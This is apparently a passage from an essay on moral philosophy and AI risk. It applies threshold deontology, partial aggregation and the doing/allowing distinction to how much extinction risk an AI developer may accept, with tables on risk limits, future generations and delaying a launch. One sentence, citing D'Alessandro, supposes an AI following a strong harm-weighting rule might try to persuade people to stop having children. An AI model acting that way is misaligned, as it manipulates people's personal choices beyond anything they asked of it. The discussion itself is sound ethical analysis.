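Jones's planner adds up everyone's gains in consumption, so enough small gains can outweigh a death. Many deontologists deny this. In an example from Frances Kamm, two people will die unless you help, and you can save only one. Saving the second would also let you cure a bystander's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat should not decide who lives, because it is trivial compared with the life each person stands to lose.

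Kamm accepts some adding up of harms across people. On this kind of view, which philosophers call partial aggregation, enough people facing paralysis can outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people with headaches can. Alex Voorhoeve tests whether a harm is serious enough to compete with a death by asking whether you may spare yourself that harm instead of saving a stranger's life. You may do so to save your legs, but not to avoid a headache.

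By this test, most of the extra income AI might bring rich people does not count towards a threshold. Cheaper holidays and faster computers for eight billion people would not justify one death. Income still matters where it prevents deaths, for example by paying for clean water or a clinic, but then it is the lives saved that count towards the threshold, and the money from AI has to reach the people who need it.

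The test is less clear about very large gains. Few people think they must give up half their income for life to save one stranger, so by Voorhoeve's standard a permanently doubled income might be serious enough to compete with a death. For a family that can't afford school or medicine, it surely is. For an American with a high salary, it is harder to argue that a second doubling is comparable to losing a leg.

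A rule that small benefits can never justify any risk of death would also forbid crossing the street to buy a newspaper. A partial aggregationist can avoid this by treating a tiny chance of death as a tiny harm. Each person can then weigh a one-in-a-billion risk of death against cheaper electricity. A 5% risk is large enough that cheaper electricity would not count against it. On this view, small gains in income can justify a very small risk of extinction but not a large one, however many people gain.

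### Deaths that nobody causes

Preventing deaths from ageing is the strongest benefit that AI developers can offer. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* answers the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by observing that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, so Bostrom considers both building superintelligence and not building it dangerous.

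Many deontologists would reply that the two paths are dangerous in different ways, because causing harm is worse than allowing it. This distinction explains why the surgeon may not take the organs and, as D'Alessandro points out, why you may leave one drowning person to rescue three others. Developers who hold back do not cause the diseases that people then die of, but if their AI kills everyone, they have caused those deaths. On this view, a life saved from ageing still counts, but for less than a life taken.

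A government that bans AI stops someone else from attempting a rescue. Taking away a rescuer's rope is usually worse than failing to throw your own. But if pulling the rope might bring a cliff down on a village, the villagers are justified in stopping the rescuer. A ban on risky AI is closer to the second case, as long as the danger is real and the government has no safer way to allow the rescue.

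The distinction also weakens the excuse that another company would build the AI anyway. McMahan notes that, under the argument against risking a wrong, a country must not use nuclear weapons itself, while preventing others from using them is a separate duty. Similarly, a constraint against killing applies to each developer's own acts. Preventing a rival's worse AI could count as a benefit, but it would have to be large enough to reach the threshold.

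D'Alessandro favours a principle from Charlotte Unruh, under which causing harm is no worse than allowing it when the act, judged beforehand, does not increase anyone's risk of harm. This could help defend a developer whose AI would improve everyone's chances, but whether it would improve them depends on the period considered. A healthy 20-year-old has well under a 1% chance of dying in the next ten years, so an AI with a 5% risk of extinction makes an early death much more likely. Over a whole lifetime, that person is certain to die without new medicine, so the AI cannot raise their risk of dying. Applying Unruh's principle therefore requires deciding whether the relevant harm is dying at all or dying young.

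### The chance of killing, or the killing

In the standard examples of a benefit large enough to override the prohibition on killing, the killing and the benefit occur in the same outcome, as when one person dies and a million live. An AI that either saves everyone or kills everyone is different, because if it kills everyone, there is no benefit to justify the deaths. Nuclear deterrence had the same structure. The hoped-for peace came from being ready to retaliate, and retaliation itself would have achieved nothing worth the slaughter.

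If the threshold applies to the killing itself, extinction can therefore never be justified, but a developer still needs to know how large a chance of causing it is acceptable. Prohibiting every act that has any chance of causing extinction would rule out nearly everything. Ignoring chances below some cutoff brings back the problem that small risks add up.

The threshold could apply to the gamble instead, by comparing the lives a developer can expect to save with those it can expect to take. That gives clear answers, but it lets a large enough benefit justify almost any risk short of certainty. D'Alessandro quotes a compromise from the philosopher Barrington, who thinks the correct theory would forbid acts that are likely enough to violate a duty, whatever the consequences, but would let good consequences justify small enough risks. Many people think about danger this way. They accept a vaccine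 with a rare fatal side effect, but would refuse to give healthy children a drug that kills one in five, however much good it did the rest. The compromise still requires someone to choose the probability at which the absolute ban begins.

### How much risk a multiple allows

The following illustration applies the threshold to the gamble. Suppose a developer must expect to save k lives for every life the developer expects to take, that success saves everyone now alive, and that failure kills them all. With N people and an extinction risk of x, the rule is

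(1 − x) × N ≥ k × x × N,

which holds when x is at most 1/(1 + k). If success saves only a share s of people, the limit is s/(s + k).

| Lives saved required per life taken (k) | Limit if success saves everyone | Limit if success saves one person in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 33% | 5% |
| 10 | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |

Even with k = 1, the limit is far below Bostrom's 97%, because this rule counts lives but not the extra years each survivor gains. Under the commonsense judgments about the surgeon and the million lives, k is between three and a million, so the limit is between 25% and one in a million. Nearly every risk discussed for AI falls within that range, and someone who accepts both judgments could still either accept or reject an AI with a 5% risk.

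The surgeon example may also overstate k for AI. The surgeon kills a patient deliberately and uses the body, whereas a developer would kill by accident. Most people accept steering a runaway tram away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one, which suggests a multiple of five or less for deaths that are a side effect. But a developer, unlike the tram driver, creates the danger in the hope of saving people from something else. Neither example is close enough to AI development to determine k.

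The right-hand column applies better to AI that improves medicine without ending ageing. Halving cancer deaths, for example, would save far fewer than eight billion people. A developer who relies on the 9% limit for k = 10 is assuming the most optimistic forecast of what AI can do.

### Adding future people

Counting future generations adds to the harm side of the rule, by an amount that depends on whether preventing a life counts as taking one. The table keeps k at 10 and assumes that success saves everyone now alive. The middle column treats each future life lost as a killing and weights it by k, while the last column counts it once.

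| Future lives that extinction would prevent | Limit if counted as killings | Limit if counted once |
|---|---|---|
| None counted | 9% | 9% |
| 8 billion | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| 10¹⁶ | 1 in 12.5 million | 1 in 1.25 million |

A threshold deontologist has good reason to prefer the last column, because someone who never exists has not been killed. In that column, the constraint hardly affects the limit if there are 10¹⁶ future lives. Raising k from 10 to 100 leaves it at about 1 in 1.25 million, because the loss of the future outweighs everything else. The limits are higher if success also gives future people large benefits they would not otherwise get.

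McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, made a similar argument. He argued that counting future generations made nuclear war far worse than Soviet domination, which justified accepting a larger rise in the probability of domination for the same fall in the probability of war. He concluded that unilateral nuclear disarmament, with a non-nuclear defence, was better than American policy at the time.

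Applying the multiple to future people can backfire, however. D'Alessandro, who asks what might happen if developers gave AI systems deontological rules, shows how weighing harms much more heavily than benefits can count against having children. Every life contains pain as well as pleasure. If parents cause both, and the good must be ten times the bad, then having a child is wrong unless the child's life will be extraordinarily good. An AI that followed this rule might try to persuade people to stop reproducing. A multiple of two might allow for many ordinary lives, but D'Alessandro notes that such a weak constraint begins to look like consequentialism.

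A deontologist can protect future people without adding up the value of their lives. According to Rohlfing (2023), in *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence*, Joseph Nye's defence of "just deterrence" rests on the principle that people born later should have about the same chance of survival as we do, and about the same access to other things that matter. Rohlfing disputes Nye's use of this principle to defend deterrence. Applied to AI, it would rule out a 5% risk of extinction unless the AI reduced other dangers to survival by about as much. Longer lives for the present generation would not compensate for the added risk.

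### When waiting is possible

So far we have compared launching AI with never launching it. This favours the developer, because it credits the launch with every life that AI could save among people now alive. If waiting would make the AI safer, the developer could launch later, and most of those people would still be alive to benefit. The only extra lives saved by launching now would be those of people who would have died during the delay.

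Suppose the extinction risk is 5% today and would fall to 1% after ten years of safety work. About 62 million people now die each year, so at that rate about 620 million would die during the wait. Ignoring births, the expected numbers are as follows.

| Comparison | Extra lives saved | Extra lives taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now instead of never | 7.6 billion | 400 million | 19 |
| Launch now instead of waiting | 589 million | 326 million | 1.8 |
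| Wait ten years instead of never launching | 7.3 billion | 74 million | 99 |

With k = 10, a developer may launch now if the only alternative is never to launch, but not if the developer could wait. The option to wait lowers the risk limit for an immediate launch from 9% to about 1.7%. Even if ten years of work cut the risk only from 5% to 4.5%, an immediate launch would be ruled out in this example, because it would save fewer than nine extra lives for each extra life taken.

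Walzer's test supports the same conclusion, because an emergency excuses violating rights only when there is no alternative. The best argument against delay is the 620 million people who die during the wait, and a deontologist can't dismiss their deaths by saying that nobody killed them. The constraint outweighs these deaths only because it gives extra weight to killing, and with k = 1 the argument against delay would succeed. The case for waiting would also fail if safety work achieved nothing during the ten years or if a less careful developer launched first.

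### Whether the threshold is a price

In this form, a threshold view trades extinction risk against benefits at a finite rate, so a larger benefit justifies a larger risk. With k = 10, a 1% risk of killing 8 billion people, or 80 million expected deaths, requires an expected 800 million lives saved. A developer who accepts a threshold but refuses to name k still relies on some value of k when deciding to launch.

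Economists could include the multiple in their calculations. In the example of a doubled income, counting the loss ten times lowers the risk cutoff from about 9% to about 1%. A deontologist who let income count would then accept Jones's method and disagree only about how much weight to give the loss. The philosopher Saul Smilansky holds that moderate deontology is a kind of pluralism, which weighs several moral considerations against each other. Cook answers that it is still properly deontological, but both descriptions allow large enough benefits to override the prohibition.

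But this price is unusual because it depends on who creates the risk. Suppose a government with k = 10 could use the same resources to remove a natural 1% risk of extinction or to save 100 million patients. Removing the risk saves 80 million lives on average, and the government would be allowing deaths either way, so it saves the patients. But it would refuse to create a 1% risk with an AI that saved 700 million. An economist who looked only at the first choice would conclude that the government accepts a 1% risk of extinction in return for 100 million lives, and would greatly underestimate the benefit it would require before letting a developer create that risk.

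Consent can remove the multiple for people who accept the risk, and at this price, small gains in income cannot justify large risks. For someone who adds Barrington's absolute ban, no benefit can justify a risk above a certain probability. With k = 10 and a ban on risks above 5%, for instance, a developer could justify a 2% risk by saving enough lives but could never justify a 6% risk, even with an AI that would end ageing. Such a person still has to explain why the ban begins at 5%, since Alexander's charge that k is arbitrary applies equally to that threshold.
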